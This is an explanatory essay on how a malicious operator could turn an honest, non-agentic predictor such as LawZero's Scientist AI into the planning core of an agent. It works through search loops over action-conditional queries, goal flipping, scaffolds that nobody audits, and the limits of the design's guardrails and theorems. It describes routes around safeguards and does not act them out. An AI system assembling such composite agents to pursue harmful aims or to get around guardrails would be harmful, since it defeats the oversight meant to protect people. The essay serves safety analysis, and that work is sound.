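# Malicious use of an honest scientific predictor as the planning core of an agent

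## What an honest, non-agentic predictor is

An honest predictor is a model that gives its best probability for a statement, whatever effect the answer will have. Some AI safety researchers propose building very capable AI as a system that forecasts and explains but has no goals of its own and no power to act. The main proposal is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. They hope to get the benefits of a very intelligent machine without the danger that it will pursue aims its makers never chose, though some of the people who use it may still have bad aims.

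Suppose a grower with a large greenhouse has access to such a predictor. She asks how likely it is that this year's tomato crop will exceed 50 tonnes if she keeps the night temperature at 16 degrees, and the predictor returns 0.31. This is an action-conditional query, a question of the form "how likely is outcome Y if someone takes action A?" She then writes a short program that runs the same query for several thousand combinations of temperature, watering and lighting, picks the combination with the highest probability and sends it to the greenhouse controls. The predictor has not recommended any action or operated the controls. But the grower, her program and the predictor together steer the greenhouse towards a large crop, and they can adjust when the weather changes, because the program can rerun the queries with the new weather included. The predictor is the planning core of this arrangement,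 the part of an agent that forecasts the results of each candidate action.

The grower is the operator, the person or group that queries the predictor and decides what to do with its answers. An operator with a malicious aim could use the same procedure with another outcome in place of the tomato crop. Most of the published safety work on the Scientist AI is about whether the predictor itself is safe. A separate question is whether the design, or rules about who may use it, would stop such an operator.

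### Probability, conditioning and the posterior

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the available information supports a statement. Conditioning on something means recalculating the probability assuming it is true, and P(y | x) denotes the probability of y given x. Bayesian statistics treats learning as conditioning. A reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to rival theories before the data come in, and conditions it on the data to get the posterior.

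Say the grower finds a wilted plant. From experience, she gives thirst a probability of 0.8 and root disease 0.2. She waters the plant, but the next morning it is still limp. She would expect that one time in ten if the cause were thirst and nine times in ten if it were disease. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.08 for thirst and 0.18 for disease, and dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.69. She then wants to know whether repotting would save the plant. If repotting works in 30 per cent of thirst cases and 60 per cent of disease cases, she can average the two forecasts, weighted by the posterior probabilities, and get about 0.51 without deciding which theory is right.

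*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out the Scientist AI, proposes doing this arithmetic over a vast range of theories. The prior falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets far more weight. Bengio and his colleagues see the averaging as a safety feature. If two explanations are equally good and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average still assigns a large probability to harm, whereas ordinary training may produce a model that assigns all the probability to either one. No computer can carry out the full average, so a neural network has to learn to approximate it.

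An answer to an action-conditional query must distinguish observing an action from choosing it. Growers turn the heating up in cold weeks, so in old records strong heating may go together with poor crops. Someone who observes strong heating should therefore lower their forecast of the crop, but someone deciding whether to turn the heating up should not, because the cold did the damage. Statisticians write the second case as P(y | do(a)), the probability of y under an intervention that sets a. Estimating it requires a model of what causes what, which the Scientist AI's designers want their system to learn. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview of May 2026 by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, lists questions they would like such a system to answer, including whether a policy will lower carbon emissions and whether steering left will avoid a collision. Both are action-conditional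 queries, so the grower's questions are an ordinary use of the system.

### How the Scientist AI is put together

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account. It divides the system into three stages, called ingest, predict and deploy.

In the first stage, software rewrites the training data to separate facts from communication acts. Facts are direct measurements, outputs of executed computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a particular time and place. The developers call this contextualization. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example that the Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, they argue,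 an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would only learn more about the people who make it. People also write to persuade, flatter and get their way, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns to imitate the pursuit of goals. When the data instead records that somebody wrote the text, the model has to explain the writer's goals rather than adopt them.

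The second stage trains the Predictor, written Q. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability of y given x and the training data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from July 2026, gives a simple example in which the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05. The training objective measures how far Q departs from the posterior, and it reaches zero only when the two agree on every query. The Predictor is also stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory of earlier queries. This makes it harder for a hidden plan inside the model to stretch over many answers, but it does little to stop the grower, whose own program can keep the records.

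For questions too hard for a single pass through a neural network, the design adds an Explainer, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the generator. It suggests statements that may be relevant to the question, such as a possible cause or a step in a proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several such sets of suggestions. Whenever a source claims something, the Explainer must include the bare hypothesis that the claim is true, so that the Predictor is trained to judge whether claims are true as well as to predict what sources say. The Explainer is otherwise unconstrained. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the neutral part of the system checks them.

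The third stage connects the Predictor to its users through a scaffold, which is ordinary code that sends the Predictor queries and uses its answers. The scaffold includes a guardrail that withholds an answer when the Predictor itself predicts that releasing it would raise the chance of harm too much. The user then gets a symbol that means "no prediction" instead of a number. According to LawZero's press release on the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can audit handles any action the wider system needs, such as searching or using tools.

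### Honesty, calibration and consequence-invariance

The 2026 paper defines honesty narrowly. A predictor is honest if it is calibrated and non-strategic, meaning that the prior, the model class and the data determine its answers, with no influence from any preference about the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or computing power.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which a calibrated forecaster assigns a 30 per cent chance of rain. The 2025 paper contrasts this with a football pundit who hedges to protect his reputation and a newcomer who feels certain that the team with the star player will win. But a forecaster who answers 30 per cent every day, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated and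 doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. The operator in the greenhouse needs forecasts that also distinguish one action from another. The developers want such forecasts too, because scientific work requires them.

They pay special attention to confident errors, where the Predictor gives a near-certain answer (say, above 95 per cent) but the true posterior is lower (say, below 90). Under their assumptions, the share of such errors among the queries users will typically ask shrinks towards zero as training continues. They concede that with finite training, some rare queries may still get an overconfident answer.

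Consequence-invariance is the requirement that training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. LawZero explains the worry with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can make himself right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor whose forecasts influence the world could acquire a similar habit if its training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release. So the developers train it on a fixed set of data. They forbid rewarding it for later effects or choosing between versions of the model by how their forecasts fared once people had acted on them. Records of what happens after release may enter a later dataset as ordinary data, but they are never used to grade the predictor.

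The 2026 paper includes a toy case in which a marker moves left or right along a line and the predictor's published forecasts influence each step. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions as mirror images, so if it pulls the marker towards a point on the right, it must pull equally towards the matching point on the left. The predictor therefore cannot steer the marker towards one chosen spot off centre. According to the paper, it could still steer the marker towards the centre, because the centre is its own mirror image.

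All of this restricts how developers select a predictor, but the predictor can still forecast consequences. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that training may include questions about what would follow from an action, including harmful outcomes. The guardrail needs such forecasts to work. The predictor uses the same ability to answer the grower's thousands of questions, and consequence-invariance does not affect which answers she acts on.

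### The three pillars of agency

Why do the developers call such a system non-agentic? The 2025 paper breaks agency down into three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale, an example from the later overview, can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures purely by what the evidence supports has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its makers counted one category double. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows.

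Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that an AI needs all three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness) to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most risks of losing control. Their design restricts two of them for redundancy. It limits affordances, since the Predictor can only return the best estimate of a probability, and it aims to eliminate goal-directedness through the way the Predictor learns. The design tries to increase intelligence rather than restrict it.

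This is a reasonable account of the Predictor by itself, but both restricted pillars are easy to supply from outside. The grower brings a goal, and her greenhouse controls are affordances. She lacked knowledge of how thousands of settings would turn out, which is the one pillar the Scientist AI provides in full. The 2025 paper similarly notes that a language model trained only to reproduce the statistics of human text has no goals, but that a suitable scaffold can write a goal into its input at every step and use the model in a goal-directed way.

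### What the developers say about misuse

LawZero's researchers have acknowledged this problem from the start. In the summary of the 2025 paper, they warned that bad actors could turn the non-agentic system into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes. In the section on guardrails, they describe a user who builds a system that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then uses external scaffolding to carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back in would keep the combined system aware of its situation. They add that a user might do this inadvertently. The grower's method is slightly different, since she only compares outcomes and never asks what an agent would do, but it leads to the same kind of result. The researchers propose guardrails built from the Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law, and they stress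 that technical solutions alone will not be enough.

In the 2026 paper they draw the boundary more formally. Its central theorem concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set threshold even when deployed behind their guardrail. The chance that training produces one is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors to be found among randomly initialised predictors with about the same training error. The other is the factor by which training can increase that share. The authors argue, without proving it for any concrete threat, that the product is tiny, because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger again and again in a coordinated way. They illustrate this with a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that would have to wave through 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users.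 If one predictor in a hundred made any single one of those errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. (They offer the figures only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.)

This argument is about errors, but an operator who searches over actions does not need the Predictor to make any. The search works best when every forecast is right. Bengio and colleagues say that their results do not cover people who intentionally deploy an honest Predictor in harmful ways. They also leave out adversarial queries and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the Predictor. They acknowledge at the end of the abstract that the guarantees do not preclude using the Predictor as part of an agentic system, and they later add that the overall system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not.

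Despite these exclusions, the authors do address misuse. They give it as a reason never to release the bare Predictor, and an accurate guardrail should recognise many harmful requests, but they offer no proof that it would hold against a determined operator. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude in their overview that access to the system "will need to be restricted and regulated", though they also think that a safe public interface, with limits on the kinds of questions users may ask, will be easier to build than for the leading AI models of 2026. According to LawZero's July account, this kind of training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but it doesn't produce a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no attachment to that principle.

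### How much of it exists

The Scientist AI is still largely a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests of its assumptions and an efficient way to approximate the posterior to future work. In May 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with trials of each component at increasing scale. The 2025 plan allowed for a quicker first step, fine-tuning an existing frontier model to serve as a guardrail, before training the full predictor from scratch.

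In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero will spend the money on computing infrastructure and a larger research team, among other things. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and the system will first be used to monitor other companies' AI agents and block actions that carry too much risk. The predictor will score actions that something else has proposed, much as it does for the grower, except that the score will measure harm and a high score will stop the action. Until the full system exists, nobody can test how it behaves in the hands of a malicious operator, so arguments about such misuse have to rest on the logic of the design and on evidence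 from other models.

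## How search over candidate actions turns forecasts into an agent

The grower's program repeats a short cycle. Given a goal and a list of settings, it queries the predictor about each setting, sends the one with the highest probability of success to the greenhouse controls, adds the result to its description of the greenhouse and starts again. In symbols, each round computes

a* = argmax P(G | s, do(a)), taken over all a in A.

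G is the goal, written as a statement that will turn out true or false. A is the set of candidate actions, and a is any one of them. The situation s is all the information the operator gives the predictor about the present, including the results of earlier rounds. As before, do(a) means that someone chooses a rather than observing it, and P is the probability that the predictor returns. Argmax selects the action with the highest probability, which we call a*. If the predictor returns 0.22 for a night temperature of 14 degrees, 0.31 for 16 and 0.27 for 18, then a* is 16 degrees.

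The whole arrangement is a composite agent made up of the operator's goal, a proposer that supplies the candidate actions, the predictor, a selection rule (here argmax) and some means of acting. The proposer can be a person, a model or, as in the greenhouse, a plain list. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described planning as a form of reasoning in which one tries to forecast which series of steps would work best. If so, the predictor does most of the planning by answering the queries, and the program only has to compare numbers.

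Robotics researchers deliberately build agents like this. They train a world model to predict what a machine will observe next, then use it to search over possible actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls this inference-time planning and lists it as one of three main ways to get behaviour out of a predictive model. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, a fixed way of responding to situations, over many trials. Planning differs in that it uses the world model directly as part of the agent, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a research platform for such models. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that training teaches the model only to predict the next state, but people then use it to work out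 what to do.

Most of these models forecast what a robot's camera will see, so they are much narrower than the Scientist AI is meant to be. *LaLa-World* (2026) comes a little closer because its planner puts each candidate action into words before the world model predicts the result. The robotics work shows that the procedure turns forecasts into purposeful behaviour in small, well-defined tasks. Extending this result to a general predictor of statements is an inference, but a fairly small one, because the formula does not depend on the subject of the forecasts.

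### Scoring actions or asking what an agent would do

An operator can get an action from a predictor in two ways. She can score candidate actions, as above, or she can ask what a capable agent with goal G would do in her situation and then do it. The Scientist AI's developers described the second method in their 2025 warning about misuse.

To score actions, the predictor must capture how the outcome depends on the action, including actions that nobody has tried. A low average error doesn't guarantee this. *AD-WM* (2026), a paper on world models for robots, argues that if the scene changes only slightly from one moment to the next, a model that always predicts no change will have a small error. But it will give every plan the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them. Similarly, because a greenhouse changes slowly, a predictor could forecast next week's plants quite well from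 this week's without having learned much about watering. The Scientist AI's training objective would penalise such a predictor wherever the data show that watering matters, but the operator needs training to have gone far enough to correct the problem.

The operator also has a fair amount of work to do on this route, since she must state G precisely enough for the predictor to assign it a probability, supply the candidate actions, and run a query for each one.

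The second route requires a good model of agents instead. An operator could ask a chatbot for advice, but the Scientist AI's Predictor returns a probability for a statement. For each setting, the grower would have to query the statement that an expert with her goal would choose it, then adopt the setting with the highest probability. In principle she could also get the advice as text. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that their Predictor can be used for ordinary next-word prediction. For any opening of a text and any possible next word, one can construct a statement that is true if the text continues with that word. A language model computes the probabilities of these statements for all possible words. Bengio and colleagues have not tested this, and an outsider who tried it would need a query for every possible next word.

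The two routes can give different answers. Suppose most experts keep their greenhouses at 18 degrees at night because the textbooks recommend it, although 16 would do slightly better. Forecasting an expert's choice then gives 18, while scoring the settings gives 16. The grower can instead ask what an agent far more capable than any human expert would choose, but then the predictor has to work out what that agent would discover, solving the whole planning problem in one answer. If it can't, an honest predictor should spread its probability over many settings, and she learns little. Scoring breaks the same problem into much easier questions.

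The grower could also mix the two by asking which setting a grower probably chose, given that the crop succeeded. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each setting is then proportional to P(G | s, a) × P(a | s), the success rate with that setting times how often growers choose it. If 10 per cent of growers choose 16 degrees and 60 per cent choose 18, and the success rates are 0.31 and 0.27, the products are 0.031 and 0.162. The answer is therefore about five times as likely to be 18 degrees as 16, even though the crop succeeds more often at 16.

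The second route is less work for the operator. She doesn't need to list candidate actions if she can get the answer as text, and she can be vaguer about the goal, because an expert would know roughly what a grower wants. This route suits an operator who is content with competent, conventional behaviour, but one who wants to do better than existing experts has more reason to score candidate actions.

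The model does not control anything on either route. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) says that letting a language model decide which tools to use, with what inputs and in what order, "turns a predictor into an agent". Many current AI agents work this way, and a developer can prevent it by giving the model no tools. In the greenhouse, the grower's own code chooses the actions, so withholding tools from the predictor does not stop the code from choosing them.

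### From one action to a plan

Growing a crop takes more than one decision. Suppose the greenhouse has 50 possible settings, each a combination of temperature, watering and lighting, and the grower chooses one every week for 10 weeks. The goal G is a yield above a target.

The most thorough method is exhaustive search, which scores every full plan. With 50 choices in each of ten weeks, there are 50^10, or about 9.8 × 10^16, plans. Scoring them all at a million queries a second would take about 3,100 years.

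The grower can instead keep only the most promising partial plans at each step, a method known as beam search. For the first week, the program scores all 50 settings and keeps the best 20. It extends each of these with all 50 settings for the second week, scores the resulting 1,000 two-week plans and keeps the best 20, then repeats the process for each later week. This takes 50 queries for the first week and 1,000 for each of the other nine, or 9,050 in total, which is roughly ten trillion times fewer than exhaustive search.

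This method saves queries but can miss the best plan. To score a two-week plan, the predictor needs an assumption about the remaining eight weeks, which the grower must supply, for example that she will follow her usual schedule. A cool first week might score poorly under that assumption and drop out of the best 20, even if the best full plan starts that way. Keeping more partial plans makes this less likely and takes more queries. Keeping only one, called greedy search, takes 500. But Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent does not need the best plan, since several will usually be good enough.

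Tree search is more flexible than beam search, which treats every week alike. It arranges the possible plans as a tree, with a branch for each choice, and the program can explore one promising branch deeply, then return to an earlier one if the results are poor. The 2025 paper gives the example of a chess program that considers different paths before it moves, and cites the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for planning of this kind. A well-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, samples many lines of play and devotes more computation to those that have gone well so far. AlphaGo, the Go program described by Silver, Huang and colleagues in 2016, combined it with neural networks.

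A tree can also branch on things the grower does not control. Suppose next week will be bright with probability 0.6 and dull with probability 0.4. Heavy watering afterwards gives a 0.5 chance of reaching the target if the week was bright and 0.1 if it was dull. Light watering gives 0.3 and 0.2. If she has to choose now, her chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 with heavy watering and 0.26 with light. If she waits to see the weather, she can water heavily after a bright week and lightly after a dull one, which raises her chance to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. The predictor supplies the input probabilities, and the program multiplies and adds them.

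Real greenhouses have dials rather than 50 fixed settings, and a robot arm can move in endlessly many ways. For such cases, robotics researchers often use the cross-entropy method, which *LaLa-World* credits to Rubinstein (1997). As *MemWM* (2026) describes it, the planner draws a batch of random action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each will lead, and keeps those that end nearest the goal. It then draws a new batch centred on the ones it kept, and after several rounds the samples cluster around a good plan. Agrawal and colleagues' planner instead uses the model's internals to calculate how a small change in each action would change the predicted result, and adjusts the plan accordingly. On a range of object-handling and navigation tasks, it matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. But someone who can only send queries to a predictor hosted on its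 provider's machines has no access to those internals and cannot use this method.

The plans that all of these methods produce go out of date. The usual remedy is model-predictive control, which *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) defines as carrying out the first action of the best sequence, then planning again from the new state. The paper cites Negenborn and colleagues (2005) for agents that also improve their model of the world as they go. The grower can replan without improving the model. Each Monday she adds last week's temperatures and plant measurements to s, and the program searches over the remaining weeks. The first search takes 9,050 queries, the second 8,050 and the last 50, for a total of 45,500 over the season.

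| Method | Queries for the 10-week season |
|---|---|
| Score every full plan | about 9.8 × 10^16 |
| Keep the single best partial plan each week | 500 |
| Keep the best 20 partial plans each week | 9,050 |
| Keep the best 20 and replan every week | 45,500 |

Replanning makes the composite agent look purposeful. If a cold spell sets the plants back, the next search starts from the weaker plants and looks for the settings most likely to reach the target anyway. Someone watching the heating and lights would see a system that pursues a large crop and recovers from setbacks, although the predictor has only made a series of separate forecasts.

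### The same predictor with the opposite goal

Now suppose the operator wants the crop to fail, and any yield at or below the target counts as failure. The probability of failure under an action is 1 − P(G | s, do(a)), so the program must choose the action with the lowest score instead of the highest, replacing argmax with argmin. In the earlier example, it would choose 14 degrees, where the chance of success is 0.22 and the chance of failure is 0.78.

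The first week's 50 queries and their answers are word for word the same as before. From the second week the queries differ, because the program extends the 20 worst partial plans instead of the 20 best. The first grower would have received the same numbers if she had asked about those plans, so nobody has to retrain or persuade the predictor to provide them.

Planning appeals to robotics researchers partly because an agent can reuse one model of the world with different reward functions, the formulas that score outcomes, without adapting the model. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* lists this as an advantage. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), the training data contain no rewards, and the planner receives its goal only at test time, as a picture of the desired result. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), a robot learns from recordings of people playing with objects,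 both to predict what will happen and to suggest plausible movements. The goal enters only through the reward that scores the predictions, so neither the part that predicts nor the part that suggests movements depends on the goal.

The Scientist AI's own scaffold relies on the same separation. Some predictions affect what they predict, as when a forecast of a shortage sends people to the shops, so there may be several probabilities that would each prove accurate once released. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose between them, and allow it to favor a lower predicted probability of harm. The safe system therefore also ranks options by their forecast consequences. They require every such criterion to be explicit and audited. The malicious grower's criterion is explicit, since it is one line of code, but she writes her own scaffold and nobody audits it.

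### Which parts need no intelligence

Most of the loop is simple. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) prints the control loop of a robot run by a language model in only a few lines. The code gathers the context, the model picks an action, and the code carries it out and adds the result to the record. In the grower's version, the code also picks the action. It inserts each of the 50 settings into a standard sentence, sends the query, sorts the answers and passes the top-ranked setting to the heating system, all of which a person could do by hand, more slowly.

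The Scientist AI's Predictor is stateless, so the notebook s must contain anything that has to carry over from week to week. For the greenhouse, s is a table of dates, settings and measurements. This lets the composite agent follow a plan for months even though the predictor has no memory of it.

The predictor does the forecasting, which is the hard part, but only the operator can choose the goal. Proposing actions takes no intelligence when the choices are 50 settings on a control panel. It takes a great deal when they are possible drug molecules or business strategies, because nobody can list them all in advance. Observation can also be as trivial as reading a thermometer or as hard as judging from a dozen reports whether a negotiation is going well, though the operator can ask the predictor to make that judgment too.

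### Where the loop breaks

If the grower sets a vague goal such as "a good season", the predictor has to allow for several readings of the phrase. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to express such ambiguity as uncertainty, so a plan that gives heavy but tasteless tomatoes might score 0.5, and she could not tell whether the doubt concerned the tomatoes or the meaning of "good". A precise goal causes a different problem, because the program will pursue exactly what she wrote. Bengio and colleagues retell the apocryphal story of a factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. Likewise, a search that scores plans only by tonnes of tomatoes could choose one that sacrifices flavour, runs up the heating bill or damages next year's soil.

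The target also has to be within reach. If the grower asks for 500 tonnes, the predictor may return a probability near zero for every setting. In the Scientist AI's design, reported probabilities have a fixed number of binary digits, so rounding can erase tiny differences between settings and make the program's choice arbitrary. The same problem arises when nearly every plan would reach the target. The search works best between these extremes, where the choice of action noticeably changes the probability of success.

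Missing observations are harder to notice. Suppose a water pipe is blocked. The program orders more water, records that the plants received it and requests next week's forecast based on that record. The forecast may be honest and still be wrong for this greenhouse, because s contains a false statement. Replanning corrects only for what the sensors detect. If a camera records the plants wilting, the next search can take that into account, and the predictor may suggest a blocked pipe as the likely cause if someone asks. Without the camera, the program will continue until the harvest to order water that doesn't reach the plants. Forecasts can also be less reliable for unusual plans, which a search is quite likely to find.

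Slow execution limits how often the loop can correct itself. A search of 9,050 queries takes about two and a half hours at one query a second, which is fast enough for a weekly decision. At one query a minute it takes more than six days, and the measurements it started from are out of date by that much when it finishes. Acting can take even longer. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* has its robot take a single step and check the result before choosing the next, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. That works when a step takes seconds. The grower gets ten steps in a season and learns only at the end whether she reached her target. An operator whose plan depends on builders, couriers or committees may get even fewer steps and has to rely on longer forecasts between them.

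## Whether the goal moves from the model to its operator

A short argument leads from the greenhouse to the malicious operator:

1. An AI system poses the dangers that Bengio and his colleagues describe only if it combines intelligence, goals and means of acting.
2. An honest predictor has intelligence, but it has no goals and hardly any means of acting.
3. An operator who searches over actions supplies a goal and the means of acting.
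4. The composite agent therefore has all three, and it can pose the same dangers.

The argument assumes that danger requires three properties, but its conclusion follows only if those properties are also enough to make an agent dangerous. The grower's composite agent has all three, and the worst it is likely to do is ruin a crop. The argument works better as a claim about degree. A composite agent becomes more dangerous as its predictor improves, its operator's aim becomes more harmful and its means of acting widen. Those means can range from the grower's heating system to a company's staff, money and suppliers.

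Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. They say the Scientist AI averages over both and has no urge to run an experiment that would decide between them, and that a user has no way to give it one. This may be true of the predictor, but an operator's goal can still lead the composite agent to experiment. Suppose two plant diseases are equally likely, and each has a treatment that saves the crop with probability 0.6 if it matches the disease and 0.1 if it doesn't. Treating the whole greenhouse at once with either treatment has a 0.35 chance of saving the crop. If a trial on one bench would reveal the disease in time, a plan that starts with the trial raises that chance to 0.6. The search therefore picks the plan with the trial, and the composite agent behaves as if it were curious.

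### What counts as having a goal

Whether the predictor has goals depends on the definition. Fornasiere and colleagues count a preference as a goal only if it breaks a prior symmetry, favoring one outcome over others that are otherwise equal. A forecast of 0.31 for a large crop therefore does not indicate a preference for a small one, because the evidence already makes the two outcomes unequal.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea using a shuffle σ, which swaps possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle. The exact posterior passes this test because the shuffle changes neither the prior nor the data. A useless predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also passes. A real predictor will fail in places through ordinary errors, so the developers instead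 require the training process to be invariant, which they admit is hard to certify from the outside. The test also cannot be applied where no suitable shuffle exists. For example, a shuffle that simply exchanges large tomato crops for small ones is unlikely to exist, because it would have to preserve the logic of the entire world.

The composite agent clearly fails the informal version of the test, since its choice of setting depends on which outcome the operator prefers.

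Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a different test, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to affect the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. It slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so it goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it will go left instead. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider.

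Kenton and colleagues cut causal links to find out what a system adapts for. The mouse stops adapting once its choice no longer affects where it ends up. Suppose the grower rewires her heater so that it cools, and records this in her notes. The forecasts change, and so do the settings that her program picks. If she then disconnects the program from the greenhouse, every setting gets the same score and the program no longer responds to the heater. But an honest predictor would still revise its forecasts to fit the rewired heater, even if those forecasts affected nothing. So its forecasts change to match what happens in the greenhouse, not to produce a larger crop.

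The predictor is not entirely free of goals on this account, however. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater, and they treat most trained systems the same way. The predictor and its training process together would adapt to whatever reduces the training error, so they form an agent whose goal is accuracy. Because the training data are fixed, nothing the predictor causes in the world can improve its score. The second premise should therefore say only that an honest predictor has no goals about the effects of its answers.

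Kenton and colleagues also analyse a system much like the grower's. In actor-critic learning, the critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is to match the true reward, and the actor's is to follow the critic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had questioned this kind of analysis because an apparently reasonable diagram treats only the critic as an agent and so wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. When Kenton and colleagues redraw the actor and critic as a single agent, the incentive to control the reward appears.

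In the greenhouse, the predictor takes the critic's place and the selection rule takes the actor's. Someone who inspected either part alone would find no attempt to grow tomatoes. An ordinary critic usually learns from the results of the actor's choices. Consequence-invariance forbids such feedback in the Scientist AI, which should keep aims out of the predictor. The combined system's incentive, however, comes from the way its parts are connected.

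By seeking a high number from the predictor, the grower's program also seeks a large crop, at least while the forecasts are accurate. One might object that these are different goals. Everitt and colleagues made a similar argument in 2021 about systems that recommend online content. They argued that such a system would have no incentive to change a user's opinions if it maximised the clicks predicted by a model of that user. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model was built. If it was learned from the behaviour of past users, a change in how people react to content would alter the predictions and then the recommendations, so the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The same reasoning applies to the grower's program, because the predictor's numbers depend on how tomatoes react to cold.

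*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that this test relies on special variables that describe how each part of a system works, and that Kenton and colleagues do not define which variables qualify. The same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram that includes these variables but not in one that omits them. The paper instead measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A program that always picks the best of 50 settings scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, the maximum for one choice among 50, while a program that picks at random scores zero.

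The composite agent therefore gets the maximum score, but the predictor's score depends on who uses its answers. If nobody uses them, they cannot affect the crop and the score is zero. If the grower uses them, the predictor appears to some extent to pursue large crops, because someone who wanted a large crop would also give her honest forecasts. If the operator wants the crop to fail, the same forecasts make the predictor appear to pursue failure. It would be odd to say that the predictor had changed its goal when it gave both people the same answers. To find out whether the goal belongs to the predictor or its operator, one has to compare the same predictor under different operators.

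In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that another sign of intention is reliably reaching an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. They compare this to finding a needle in a haystack, which takes some signal of how close one is. Their training process gives the predictor no such signal about its effects on the world, but the operator can get one by asking the predictor for P(G | s, do(a)), the probability of reaching goal G if action a is taken in state s.

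### A walk that only the operator can steer

A toy case in the same paper shows the difference. A marker starts at 0 on a line and moves one place left or right at each step. Its probability of moving right is the one the predictor has published for that step, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Publishing any forecast in this range therefore makes it true, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one such forecast to another.

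To steer the marker to position 10, a predictor would have to publish a probability above 1/2 at every position below 10 and below 1/2 at every position above it. Let b(z) be the published probability at position z minus 1/2. If all possible published forecasts are equally likely beforehand, as Bengio and colleagues assume, then exchanging left and right is one of the permitted shuffles, and invariance requires b(−z) = −b(z). A predictor that pushes the marker up towards 10 from position 5 has a positive b there, so its b must be negative at −5, where it pushes the marker further from 10. Therefore, no consequence-invariant predictor can steer the marker to 10 from every position.

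An operator now chooses which forecast to publish. At each step she asks the predictor how likely the marker is to move towards 10 if she publishes 3/4, and how likely if she publishes 1/4. When the marker is below 10, the honest answers are 3/4 and 1/4, so she publishes 3/4. When it is above 10, the answers are reversed, so she publishes 1/4. The marker takes 20 steps on average to reach 10, and in the long run it is within two places of 10 about 93 per cent of the time. If she had published 1/2 at every step, it would have wandered along the line without settling.

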